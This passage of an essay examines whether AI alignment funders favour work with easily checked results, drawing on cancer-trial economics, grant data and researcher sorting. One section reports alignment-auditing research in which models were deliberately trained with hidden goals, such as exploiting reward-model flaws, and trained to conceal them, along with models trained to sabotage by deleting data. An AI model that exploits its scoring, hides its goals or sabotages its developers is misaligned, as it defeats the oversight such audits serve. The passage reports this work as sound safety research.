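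Some grants also count against the premise that funders favour visible results. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun guesses that one researcher who does ambitious safety work could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious work at an AI company, and calls job and funding incentives "biased against research ambition". In the same discussion, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker recalled about $40 million in grants over the previous year for more ambitious research. These grants show that funders make exceptions, but ambitious research isn't always hard to check, and the premise only has to hold on average.

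Some researchers stay on a problem for years with little to show for it, out of conviction or because they have already put so much into it. Charles Darwin took about 20 years to publish the theory of natural selection. But he had family money and no grant to renew, so his case also shows how much easier it is to persist without a funder. Researchers can earn credit for explaining a difficulty as well as for overcoming one. Alice took up her problem because of a document that mostly explained why it was hard. If she had published what she learned about the difficulty, her funders might have had something to reward.

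### When money buys checkability

Researchers can sometimes make a claim checkable by spending money on it, although this section has so far treated checkability as a fixed property of a subfield's claims. In those cases funding does cause visible progress, in a less obvious way, by making the claims checkable.

Auditing AI models for hidden goals is a good example. Auditors normally don't know the right answer in advance, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or they missed it. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic got around this problem by training a model to have a goal they had chosen, which was to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring models that developers use when training on human preferences. For instance, the model learned that needless decimal places and film recommendations would earn higher scores, and it added them to its answers. The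 researchers then trained it to conceal what it was doing.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The organisers knew the goal, so they could mark each team's answer right or wrong. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described making the answer key as a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" that required several new techniques, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

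Money therefore led to progress in stages. It paid for the salaries and computing power used to produce a model with a known secret. Because the secret was known, researchers could check the auditors' claims, which helped them learn which methods worked. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that methods from the exercise informed Anthropic's later audits of production models.

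If money made some results checkable, comparing only subfields whose results are equally checkable leaves out part of money's effect. This makes it hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of checkability. Similarly, a study of whether exercise prolongs life would miss the benefits that come through fitness if it compared joggers only with equally fit people who never exercise.

With more planted behaviours, auditing begins to resemble the parts of machine learning that have benchmarks. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or showing undue enthusiasm to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits, and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each. The researchers could calculate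 success rates only because they already knew which behaviour each model had. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in about 37% of audits. With the best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, the rate was above 50%.

However, the money paid for a test of a limited claim, that a technique finds goals planted in a particular way. The method of planting greatly affects the results. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents that described it and others through example conversations. Before any training to conceal the behaviour, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. Concealment training reduced both rates, but the models trained on documents were still substantially easier to audit. If two deliberate ways of producing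 the same behaviour give such different results, the results for a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training could differ from both.

Success in uncovering a planted goal did not fully carry over even to another model given the same goal. In the original exercise, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the scoring flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same goal in a different model, using a somewhat different training procedure, both techniques almost always failed.

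The benchmark also has a gap between a convenient measure and the desired result. Some tools reliably found evidence of a hidden behaviour when the researchers tested them in isolation, but did little to help the agent reach the right answer. The agent used them too rarely, pursued false leads, or saw the behaviour without recognising it as the one it was looking for.

In 2026 Anthropic ran another blind audit on three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. It had not trained them to hide the sabotage or evade auditors, so catching them would be weak evidence that the same auditors could catch a model that was trying to escape detection.

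To find out whether success on planted goals carries over to natural ones, researchers would need some natural hidden goals that they had confirmed by other means, and finding such goals is the purpose of auditing. Planting a wider variety of goals would help, because a technique that works on many kinds is more likely to work on the next, but it can't prove that the technique works on natural goals. Funding has made it much easier to check whether an auditing technique finds a planted goal, but it has helped much less with checking that a new model has no hidden goal, which is what a company most wants to check.

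Funding may also do more to make results checkable in some subfields than in others. Auditors could create an answer key because researchers already knew how to train a model to behave in a chosen way. It is hard to see what agent foundations researchers could build, however much funding they had, to test whether their idealised agents are a good guide to real AI systems.

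## Whether funders follow results that are easy to show

Alignment has few subfields and poor spending records, so it is hard to test whether its funders prefer work whose results they can see. Cancer research is a better place to start because companies and public bodies have run thousands of trials since the 1970s, the trials vary widely in how long they take to produce results, and regulators accept quicker measures of whether a treatment works for some cancers than for others.

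### Cancer trials that finish sooner

A company that wants approval for a cancer drug usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. A difference can appear within months if the patients are very ill, but it takes much longer if most of them would live another ten years anyway. For example, of two prostate cancer trials from 2011, a biotechnology company paid for the three-year trial of a drug for advanced disease, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial of a treatment for early disease.

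Budish, Roin and Williams examined whether this pattern holds generally in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013). They matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records and sorted patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had reached distant organs, about 10% of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients hardly changed this.

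On its own, that correlation could have other explanations, as could the one between alignment subfields. Early cancers may be scientifically harder to treat, or people with deadly cancers may want new drugs more.

Blood cancers offered a way to test these alternatives, because doctors can tell from blood cell counts whether a leukaemia treatment is working. The US drug regulator accepts such measures, called surrogate endpoints, in place of survival. Sidney Farber, who discovered chemotherapy in the 1940s, seems to have started with leukaemia partly because counting white blood cells was an accepted way to see whether a drug worked. In a sample of more recent drug approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

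At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers. Trials for other cancers also became scarcer as survival improved, but trials for blood cancers did not. The most persuasive evidence comes from the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway and a surrogate saves little time. If blood cancers attracted research for some general reason, such as easier science, rather than because the surrogate saved time, they should have had more trials there too, but they had about the same number. From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimated that each additional year of delay reduces research investment by between 7% and 23%.

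They also compared publicly and privately financed trials. For each 10-point increase in the survival rate, the number of public trials fell by 8.6% and the number of private ones by about 13%. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were public. So the profit motive strengthens the preference for quick answers, but public funders show it too. This makes the result more relevant to charitable foundations than a finding about drug companies alone would be. However, public trials may partly follow private ones, because many public trials test new uses for existing drugs.

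The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to alignment. A drug patent lasts 20 years and normally starts well before the drug goes on sale, so a long trial leaves the company less time to sell the drug under patent. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) points out that this would deter even a company that was in no hurry. A foundation that funds alignment research doesn't face this deadline. The study also counts trials, not dollars, and lacks sponsor data for about half of them.

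The cancer data also isolate only part of checkability. Specialists accept a survival result whether it took three years or 18, so the trials differ in length and cost but hardly at all in whether specialists agree on the results. In alignment, disagreement is often the bigger obstacle, and the cancer data can't show how funders respond to it. The companies were also reacting to how long an answer would take, not to earlier successes, so the data support the claim that checkability itself attracts money more than the claim that past results do.

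Cancer patients seem to have benefited from the preference for surrogates. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while the gains for other cancers were mostly among the deadliest. Budish and colleagues calculated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer trials for other cancers. They call the estimate rough, and they value the lost years at between $7 billion and $172 billion. But the direction of the effect suggests that funding went to research with a convenient measure and produced real progress because the measure was good.

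A bad measure could attract as much money as a good one. Blood levels of a protein called PSA rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer. Similarly, for most alignment benchmarks, nobody has shown that raising a model's score will make a much more capable system safer.

Finding a good surrogate can itself take decades of funding. The US government paid for the Framingham Heart Study, which established that high blood pressure and cholesterol are major risk factors for heart disease. Companies then brought almost all the main heart drugs to market by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, because its competitors would have benefited just as much.

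### When a fairly good result stops the search

A second body of evidence covers what happens once a modest result is known, whereas the cancer study concerns results that nobody has yet. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple model in which several researchers choose between projects of unknown value.

In one of their examples, five researchers choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone who picks a project receives its full value, and after the first round everyone sees what the explored projects are worth. If the researchers know nothing at the start, they do best to spread out. Each can then expect 3.6 in the first round and about 11.0 in the second, for a total of 14.6. The second-round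 figure is higher because there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 15.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who chooses it twice gets 12. One who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second (a 20% chance of 15, and otherwise the safe 6), or 11.4 in total. So everyone sensibly takes the safe project and ends up with 12 instead of 14.6, and nobody finds a project worth 15. Accurate information has made the whole group worse off, because no one is rewarded for what their exploration would teach the others.

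Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a similar game with 180 participants, who searched for gems hidden in five mountains. Showing them a medium-value gem at the start reduced the share of mountains they explored by 39 percentage points and their chance of finding the best gem by 56%. Group earnings fell by only about 5%, so participants had little reason to notice that anything had gone wrong. The effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

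The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and the gene APOA1. Research concentrated on APOA1, and scientists didn't find the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, the early leads were weak, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause by 1991.

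Two diseases are too few to establish a pattern, and scientists may find moderate leads first in diseases where breakthroughs are harder to make. To get around this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if laboratory mice have a matching one, because experiments are then cheaper. Whether those genes turn out to be moderately promising for a given disease is largely luck. Using this chance variation across several thousand diseases, they estimated that finding a moderately promising gene early made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. But their score for a gene's value depends partly on how many sources support it, so a gene could score well because many people had studied it.

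The study covers the decisions of scientists but not those of the funders behind them. The players in the game ignore what others would learn from their exploration, but a foundation that pays for much of a field gains from what any of its grantees learn. By this reasoning, the streetlight effect should be weaker in alignment philanthropy, which one donor dominates, than in genetics. It could still arise if individual grantmakers want to show successes of their own.

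Funders don't always shift towards results that are easy to check. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) followed Canadian science and engineering grants from 2001. It found that medical sciences were among the subjects that gained most, while many of those that lost ground were in the pure sciences and mathematics, even though few results are easier to check than a mathematical proof. The Canadian funder may have wanted practical benefits instead, which are also easy to show, but the study didn't measure its motives.

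### What Open Philanthropy paid for in 2024

The October 2024 forum post *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives some support to the claim that alignment funders favour measurable work. It sorted the grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, by research area and counted $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for other technical safety work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the post projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022.

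The count's author spent a few hours on it, classified most grants by name alone, and warned that it definitely contained errors. The projection matches ten months of grants scaled up to twelve, so a few large grants in November or December could have made it wrong. The public list was probably also incomplete. Open Philanthropy's own figure for technical safety in 2024 was about $50 million. If all the missing money had gone to other areas, the share for evaluations would have been about 38%, which is still large for a single subfield but much less striking.

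Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals to build benchmarks for language models. By asking for benchmarks, the funder chose to pay for something measurable, and the call drew money towards the part of alignment where outsiders can most easily see what they have bought. But the funder was paying for new tests, which might later make other research easier to check, as the Framingham study did for heart drugs, rather than rewarding evaluations for their past success. One call is also weak evidence of a funder's habits, because the following year's call may be for something else.

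The author had a different worry, that evaluations would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems appear without stopping anyone from building them. If so, the money bought visible progress but little real progress. Whether the worry is justified depends on how companies and governments respond to bad test results, which can't be learned from a list of grants.

### A count of 323 events

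The much larger compilation of grants and paper counts posted on LessWrong in July 2026 is based on 323 events. In principle, it provides the data needed to compare subfields.

| Subfield | Grants in the compilation | Papers | Main problem with the grant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | none | 25 in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 | companies paid for the work |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 69 in 2021, 657 in 2025 | leaves out company teams and investors' money |
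| Evaluations | $96.7 million | roughly in line with its grants | includes the budgets of whole government institutes |
| AI control | at least $32 million | rose after the first grants | mostly one organisation |
| Agent foundations | more than its papers would predict | very few before 2024 | keyword searches miss older work |

The grant figures leave out what companies spend and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, so the first two rows do not by themselves refute the idea that money follows visible results. If one company had an interpretability team of 30 people paid $500,000 each, their salaries would total $15 million a year, excluding computing costs. The compilation also lists $326 million under fieldbuilding, some of which presumably paid to train people who later worked in interpretability.

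The evaluations figure has the opposite problem. About two-thirds of it is money for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which do more than run evaluations. The Canadian sum is an announced budget for five years, and the Australian sum is one for four. Nearly all of the money dates from 2024 and 2025, so the subfield went from no recorded grants to almost $97 million within two years. Governments may have chosen evaluations because the results are easy to show, but they also wanted to know whether new models were dangerous, and they would have needed to find that out however hard it was.

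The compilation and the 2024 count also disagree about Open Philanthropy. The compilation lists $1.5 million in total for evaluations, but the 2024 count implies about $19 million (68% of $28 million) in that year alone. The compilation probably missed most of the grants from the benchmark call or filed them elsewhere. Because the two counts differ by a factor of more than ten for one donor and one subfield, neither can support a correlation across five or six subfields.

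For AI control, the dates of the funding are more useful than the totals because they show that the money came before the visible results. AI control is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker but trusted model watch it. Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with the idea, opened in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million that year and $10.7 million the next. It also received $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, which soon closed when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Redwood did not have a formal research agenda for AI control until 2023, and the number of papers rose later still, so past results in the subfield can't have attracted this money.

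By 2026, results were coming before funding. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, citing its record of pioneering research agendas. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four. The same funder had therefore backed Redwood when it had little to show, and later rewarded it generously for its results. A comparison that used only the first grants or only the 2026 grants would miss half of this sequence.

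### Large grants for work that is hard to check

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution funded research whose most important claims are very hard to check. Resolution had existed only since June when it announced the $160 million in July (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026), so it had no results of its own.

Resolution wants to find principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in training will keep doing so in situations nobody can control. In the launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, its founders write that all of their bets could fail and that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to work. They plan to cover several areas of theory, possibly including agent foundations. They also say that no existing non-profit in alignment theory has changed how companies train their most advanced models. A funder that required visible progress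 in a subfield would have been unlikely to choose alignment theory.

The visible evidence available to the funder was the founders' past work. The launch post lists their "strong reputations" among the reasons theorists would want to join. Geoffrey Irving was important in the early development of training on human preferences and led teams that built language models at DeepMind. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply the subject to neural networks. Irving's best-known success, in the subfield with the most visible results, helped attract money for work in a subfield with few.

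The founders also argue that theory is easier to check than critics suppose. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that theoretical research has more sources of "ground truth" than the usual practice of trying to raise a score. This is partly right, since a flawed proof can be shown to be wrong, while a flawed method may still score well on a benchmark. But the launch post acknowledges that the theorems will depend on assumptions about training that may not hold for real networks, the same gap that makes agent foundations hard to check.

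The terms of the grant suggest how a funder can deal with this. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, which are easy to verify and aren't research results. Resolution also says its purpose is to make progress or find the obstacles that show why alignment is hard. By that standard, what the imaginary newcomer Alice learned about her problem would have counted as a result.

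The grant to Jacob Tsimerman is a smaller but clearer case. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Harvard Society of Fellows' *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026) says he was a number theorist until recently and is now changing his focus to AI. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, and that he has taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. He had little or no public record in alignment when he received the grant, but his record in mathematics was very easy to check, and a prize committee had already assessed it.

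The Corrigibility Research Fund is a much smaller programme for work on AI systems that accept correction and don't resist being switched off. Manifund reports that the fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. The fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026.

| Recipient | Amount | What the funder could see in advance |
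|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | the founders' earlier research, some of it in other subfields |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | a Fields Medal in mathematics |
| Corrigibility research, new projects | $132,000 | applications |
| Corrigibility research, prizes | $75,000 | finished work |

More than a third of the corrigibility money was therefore awarded for results that already existed, which fits the premise that funders follow results that are easy to show. Finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, even in a subfield where judges disagree. Only the grants for new projects look like an exception, and Resolution received about 1,200 times as much money as those grants provided.

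The compilation's finding that funding outpaced papers in agent foundations is weaker than any of these cases. Researchers worked on the subject long before calling it "agent foundations", so a search for the phrase misses much of what they wrote. They also tended to publish on forums and their own websites. A subfield can appear overfunded simply because many of its papers weren't counted.

These grants show that funders sometimes pay for hard-to-check research on a large scale. Resolution's grant alone is about 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But the funders still seem to have relied on visible results. When they couldn't judge what a project would achieve, they looked at the person's past work, often done elsewhere.

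If funders choose people by their records, and people with strong records are spread evenly across subfields, hard-to-check subfields will get their share of the money and the correlation will be weak. If most people with strong records made them in checkable subfields and stay there, the money will go to those subfields even if funders never consider checkability. Irving and Tsimerman both moved, which is why their grants look surprising.

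Timing may matter too, because all of the grants in the table date from 2026, when donors had far more to spend than before. A funder with a small budget may spend it all on safe projects and have nothing left for riskier ones. The premise could be true of the years before 2025, when funders had less money, and less true now. A correlation that formed in those years would take time to fade.

### Does a shortage of grantmakers favour quick decisions?

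Because Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, the hours a proposal takes to judge may affect its chances. Suppose a grantmaker can assess a benchmark proposal in 20 hours, because it is obvious what the test will measure and whether the team can build it. An alignment theory proposal takes 80 hours, mostly spent consulting experts who disagree. If the two projects are equally valuable, the benchmark is worth four times as much per hour of the grantmaker's time. Even if the theory project is three times as valuable, the grantmaker does more good by approving benchmarks, as long as there are enough worthwhile ones. Most of the money then goes to the subfield that is quick to judge, even though no one in this example prefers visible results.

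The hours are invented, and no funder seems to have published real figures by subfield. Public information suggests that the shortage works somewhat differently. Coefficient Giving approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution had its confirmation after six weeks. Both decisions were quick because the applicants were easy to evaluate or because the funder already wanted something of the kind, not because the research was easy to evaluate. Coefficient Giving has also removed steps from its process, especially for grants "clearly above our bar", and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

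The size of a grant probably matters more to funders than its subject. Manifund counts 43 people on the AI-focused grantmaking teams at Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit about $1 billion this year, or roughly $23 million per person. Coefficient Giving would have to approve about 60,000 grants to spend that money at $16,500 each, the average size of a corrigibility grant. Investigating a $10 million proposal may take longer than investigating one for $16,500, but not 600 times longer. Such a funder will naturally look for a few large projects led by people it trusts.

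*Resolution (fka Sequent)* says the organisation's founders expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than a collection of small ones, and acknowledges that this gave them an advantage that might need correcting. Large organisations tend to form around established researchers or methods that can employ many people. Someone with an obscure idea and no reputation needs very little money, but a grantmaker may take as long to judge that idea as a request for several million dollars.

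Some funders avoid this problem by letting other people choose grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each, so they can approve grants without waiting for a full round. Resolution will use part of its money to fund outside researchers. If the people with the budgets know a subfield well, they can recognise good work that a generalist would need weeks to assess. They may also favour their friends and their own theories, and outsiders can't easily detect this when results are hard to check.

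There is also evidence against the simple explanation that funders choose whatever takes the least time to assess. Coefficient Giving has put more effort into finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. A funder that cared only about quick decisions would have done the reverse. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with about one full-time member of staff, expects to give away up to $40 million in 2026, so the staff time spent per dollar depends at least partly on how carefully a funder chooses to assess grants.

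### What companies add

Company managers depend less than foundations on results an outsider could check, because they work alongside the researchers and can see unpublished results. But companies also have products to sell, and research that makes a model more useful within a few months can pay for itself, unlike a theory about systems that don't exist yet. In the cancer data, private sponsors avoided slow trials more strongly than public ones did, which suggests that this commercial pressure makes a noticeable difference.

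Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that people who join a company to do something different find it hard to resist more urgent work. They were explaining why anyone should fund an independent organisation, so they had a motive to believe this. Anthropic decided to concentrate its interpretability team on work likely to help within 18 months, which is consistent with their account, but one team's priorities aren't enough to confirm it.

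Commercial value can also drive both funding and visible progress, and its effect is hard to separate from that of checkability because the same subfields tend to have both. For example, training on human preferences made chatbots more helpful, which gave companies a reason to pay for it and let millions of users see that it worked. The method might have attracted just as much money if the underlying research had been hard for outsiders to check.

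Budish and colleagues could compare private and public sponsors for the same groups of patients. A similar comparison for alignment would require each company's spending by subfield alongside foundation spending, but companies don't publish those figures. Grant data alone can be misleading, because a foundation that wants its money to make a difference will stay out of subfields that companies already pay for, however impressive their results. That may be why the compilation has no grants for training on human preferences. Anyone who looked only at philanthropy would conclude that funders avoid visible progress, even though most of the money had come from companies.

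## How researchers sort themselves between subfields

A funder that backs researchers with strong records sends its money to the subfields where they work. Where they work depends partly on who hires them and partly on their own choices. The resulting uneven spread of strong researchers, called talent sorting, can make one subfield more productive than another even when both have the same funding and equally tractable problems.

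### Rabbits and trout

The standard model of such choices comes from the economist A. D. Roy, who in 1951 imagined a village where people live by hunting rabbits or fishing for trout. Almost anyone can catch rabbits, but catching trout takes skill. Suppose half the villagers are skilled and could each catch 9 trout or 4 rabbits a day, while the rest could each catch 2 trout or 3 rabbits. If trout and rabbits sell for the same price, the skilled villagers fish and the others hunt.

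Fishers in the village bring home 9 animals a day and hunters only 3, but the fishers' average partly reflects who chose to fish. If everyone in the village fished, the average would be 5.5. A visitor who compared the two groups might advise the hunters to take up fishing, which would lower their catch from 3 to 2.

A person who would produce *a* units in one field, paid at *p* per unit, and *b* units in another, paid at *q* per unit, generally joins the first field if *p* × *a* is greater than *q* × *b*. An observer of that field sees the average of *a* among the people who joined, which usually differs from the average among everyone.

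How people sort themselves depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated. If the skills are unrelated, each field tends to attract people who are good at its work, and both fields look more productive than they would with workers chosen at random. If people who are good at one are usually good at the other, as in the village, the most able people go into the field where skill affects earnings more.

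### Where ability shows

Much of a young researcher's reward for good work comes later, as jobs, grants and reputation, and depends on how able others believe they are. Able researchers therefore gain more from working in subfields where others can easily see their ability.

Suppose employers estimate a candidate's ability by starting from the average for all researchers and adjusting it in the light of the candidate's own results:

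estimate = *w* × own result + (1 − *w*) × average

The weight *w* is high if results mostly reflect ability, and low if luck or disagreement obscures it. The table uses 0.8 for a subfield that is easy to check and 0.2 for one that is hard to check. Able researchers produce 3 units a year, ordinary ones produce 1, and the average is 2.

| | Estimate in the checkable subfield | Estimate in the hard-to-check subfield |
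|---|---|---|
| Able researcher | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary researcher | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An able researcher gains 0.6 by choosing the checkable subfield and an ordinary one loses 0.6, even though the average reward is the same in both subfields. Salaries may make the checkable subfield even more attractive, if Dan Braun is right about how much more AI companies pay for less ambitious work.

People with secure positions should feel this motive less, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. Like hard-to-check work, risky projects can leave a researcher with nothing to show for years, though they aren't necessarily hard to check.

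### Equal money, unequal output

Suppose 50 able researchers produce 3 units each and 50 ordinary ones produce 1 each. Two subfields have 50 places each and equal budgets, and each person would produce the same amount in either. If 40 of the able researchers join the checkable subfield, it produces 130 units (40 × 3 + 10 × 1), an average of 2.6 per person. The other produces 70 units (10 × 3 + 40 × 1), an average of 1.4.

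The checkable subfield now appears to get 86% more from each dollar, although the two subfields differ only in their staff. Better measurement would not remove this gap, because the subfields differ in their actual output rather than in the share of their progress that outsiders see.

The averages are also a poor guide to what more money would do. All 50 able researchers already have places, so ten new places in either subfield would go to ordinary researchers and add 10 units.

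Because the budgets in the example are equal, funding and output are not correlated until a funder reacts to output. If the funder divides next year's $20 million in proportion to this year's output, the checkable subfield gets $13 million and the other gets $7 million. If all researchers then stay in their subfields and work exactly as before, output is proportional to funding, even though the change in funding did not affect output.

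Sorting can also reinforce itself. Once employers know that researchers average 2.6 in the checkable subfield and 1.4 in the other, they will start from those figures instead of 2. With the same weights as before, they would rate an able researcher at 2.92 in the checkable subfield and 1.72 in the other, so the advantage of choosing the checkable one doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. They would rate an ordinary researcher at 1.32 in either subfield, so ordinary researchers would no longer have a reason to prefer the one where their results are harder to judge.

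### Four times the money for a small change of direction

How easily a funder could undo this sorting by paying more in the neglected subfield depends on how readily researchers move for money. The best evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, which issues calls for work on particular topics as well as funding projects that scientists propose themselves. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, and concluded that even a small change of topic requires a substantial amount.

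According to the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation. The draft describes a change of that size as qualitatively small.

Scientists' decisions to apply depended heavily on how similar a funding call was to their previous work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on a scientist's likelihood of applying as being at the 80th percentile. A scientist at the 80th percentile is already closer to the topic than most, so interest falls steeply as similarity declines.

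These estimates suggest that established researchers are slow to change subfields in response to funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund's grants for new projects averaged $16,500, about a sixtieth of the extra annual sum in Myers's draft. A grant of that size can support someone who already works on the subject or help a newcomer get started, but it is unlikely to bring in an established researcher from elsewhere. The large rise in alignment funding in 2026 may take years to change who works on what.

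The figures probably overstate how hard it is to move between some alignment subfields. A biologist who changes fields may have to replace equipment, staff and years of specialised knowledge, but an interpretability researcher who moves to evaluations can keep using the same models and much of the same code. Moving from evaluations to agent foundations, which requires years of mathematics, may be more like changing fields in biology.

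Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. Any difference in results between those grants and ordinary ones would then partly reflect differences between the scientists. Myers and Tham found that realistic changes of 15–30% in the size or length of a grant altered the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They therefore think the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what the recipients do.

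### What happens to a topic after a prize

Recognition seems to attract researchers more readily than money does. In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five from the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years, as measured by papers, citations and the movement of scientists.

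The topics began to diverge in the year after the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics were ahead on every measure.

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who stayed in the topic | 55% |
| New entrants | 37% |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% in the discipline) | 47% |

NIH funding did not explain the difference in the 2,853 topics for which the researchers had grant records. Before the prize, these topics received about the same NIH funding as their matches, or slightly less, and the amount stayed flat afterwards, but they still grew faster. If the prizes caused this growth, visible success brought researchers to a topic without any increase in NIH funding.

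The number of star scientists rose more than the number of new entrants, as the career motive predicts, since the most able scientists have the most to gain from working where others will notice. But this is weak evidence for that motive, because rising citations to a topic can turn scientists already working on it into stars.

Jin and colleagues do not claim that prizes cause growth. The experts on prize committees may recognise that a topic is about to grow before this shows in its papers and citations. The prize and the growth would then have a common cause. Growth was larger after prizes for recent work than after prizes for older work, which fits either explanation. The funding data cover only one agency, so other funders may have put more money into the winning topics.

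### How many people work on what

The most detailed recent headcount in alignment is in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers work from December 2024 to November 2025. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas, which are much narrower than the subfields compared here, and estimates the full-time staff for most of them. The largest group, with more than 500 people "in some sense", adjusts models by training on their output, including training on human preferences. The table shows some of the other groups.

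| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Evaluations of capabilities | more than 100 | 34 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 6 |
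| Agent foundations | no estimate | 10 |

People are clearly concentrated in the experimental agendas, whose results tend to be easier to check. The exact numbers are less reliable, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Many people also appear under several agendas, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Arb Research says it tried to include early and obscure work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", so it probably missed more theorists than experimenters.

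A headcount also cannot show where the ablest people are, and listed output per person is weak evidence of ability. Theory does best on that measure. The learning-theoretic agenda has two listed outputs per person, while sparse coding has fewer than one. But the lists are selections that mix blog posts with long technical papers, and the measure can easily favour a small agenda, because two or three active writers are enough to fill its list.

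### Training programmes and the supply of mentors

Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate it doubles in just under four years, so more than half of the people in it have probably arrived since late 2022. Newcomers' first choices of subfield can therefore change the distribution of staff quickly, even if established researchers rarely move.

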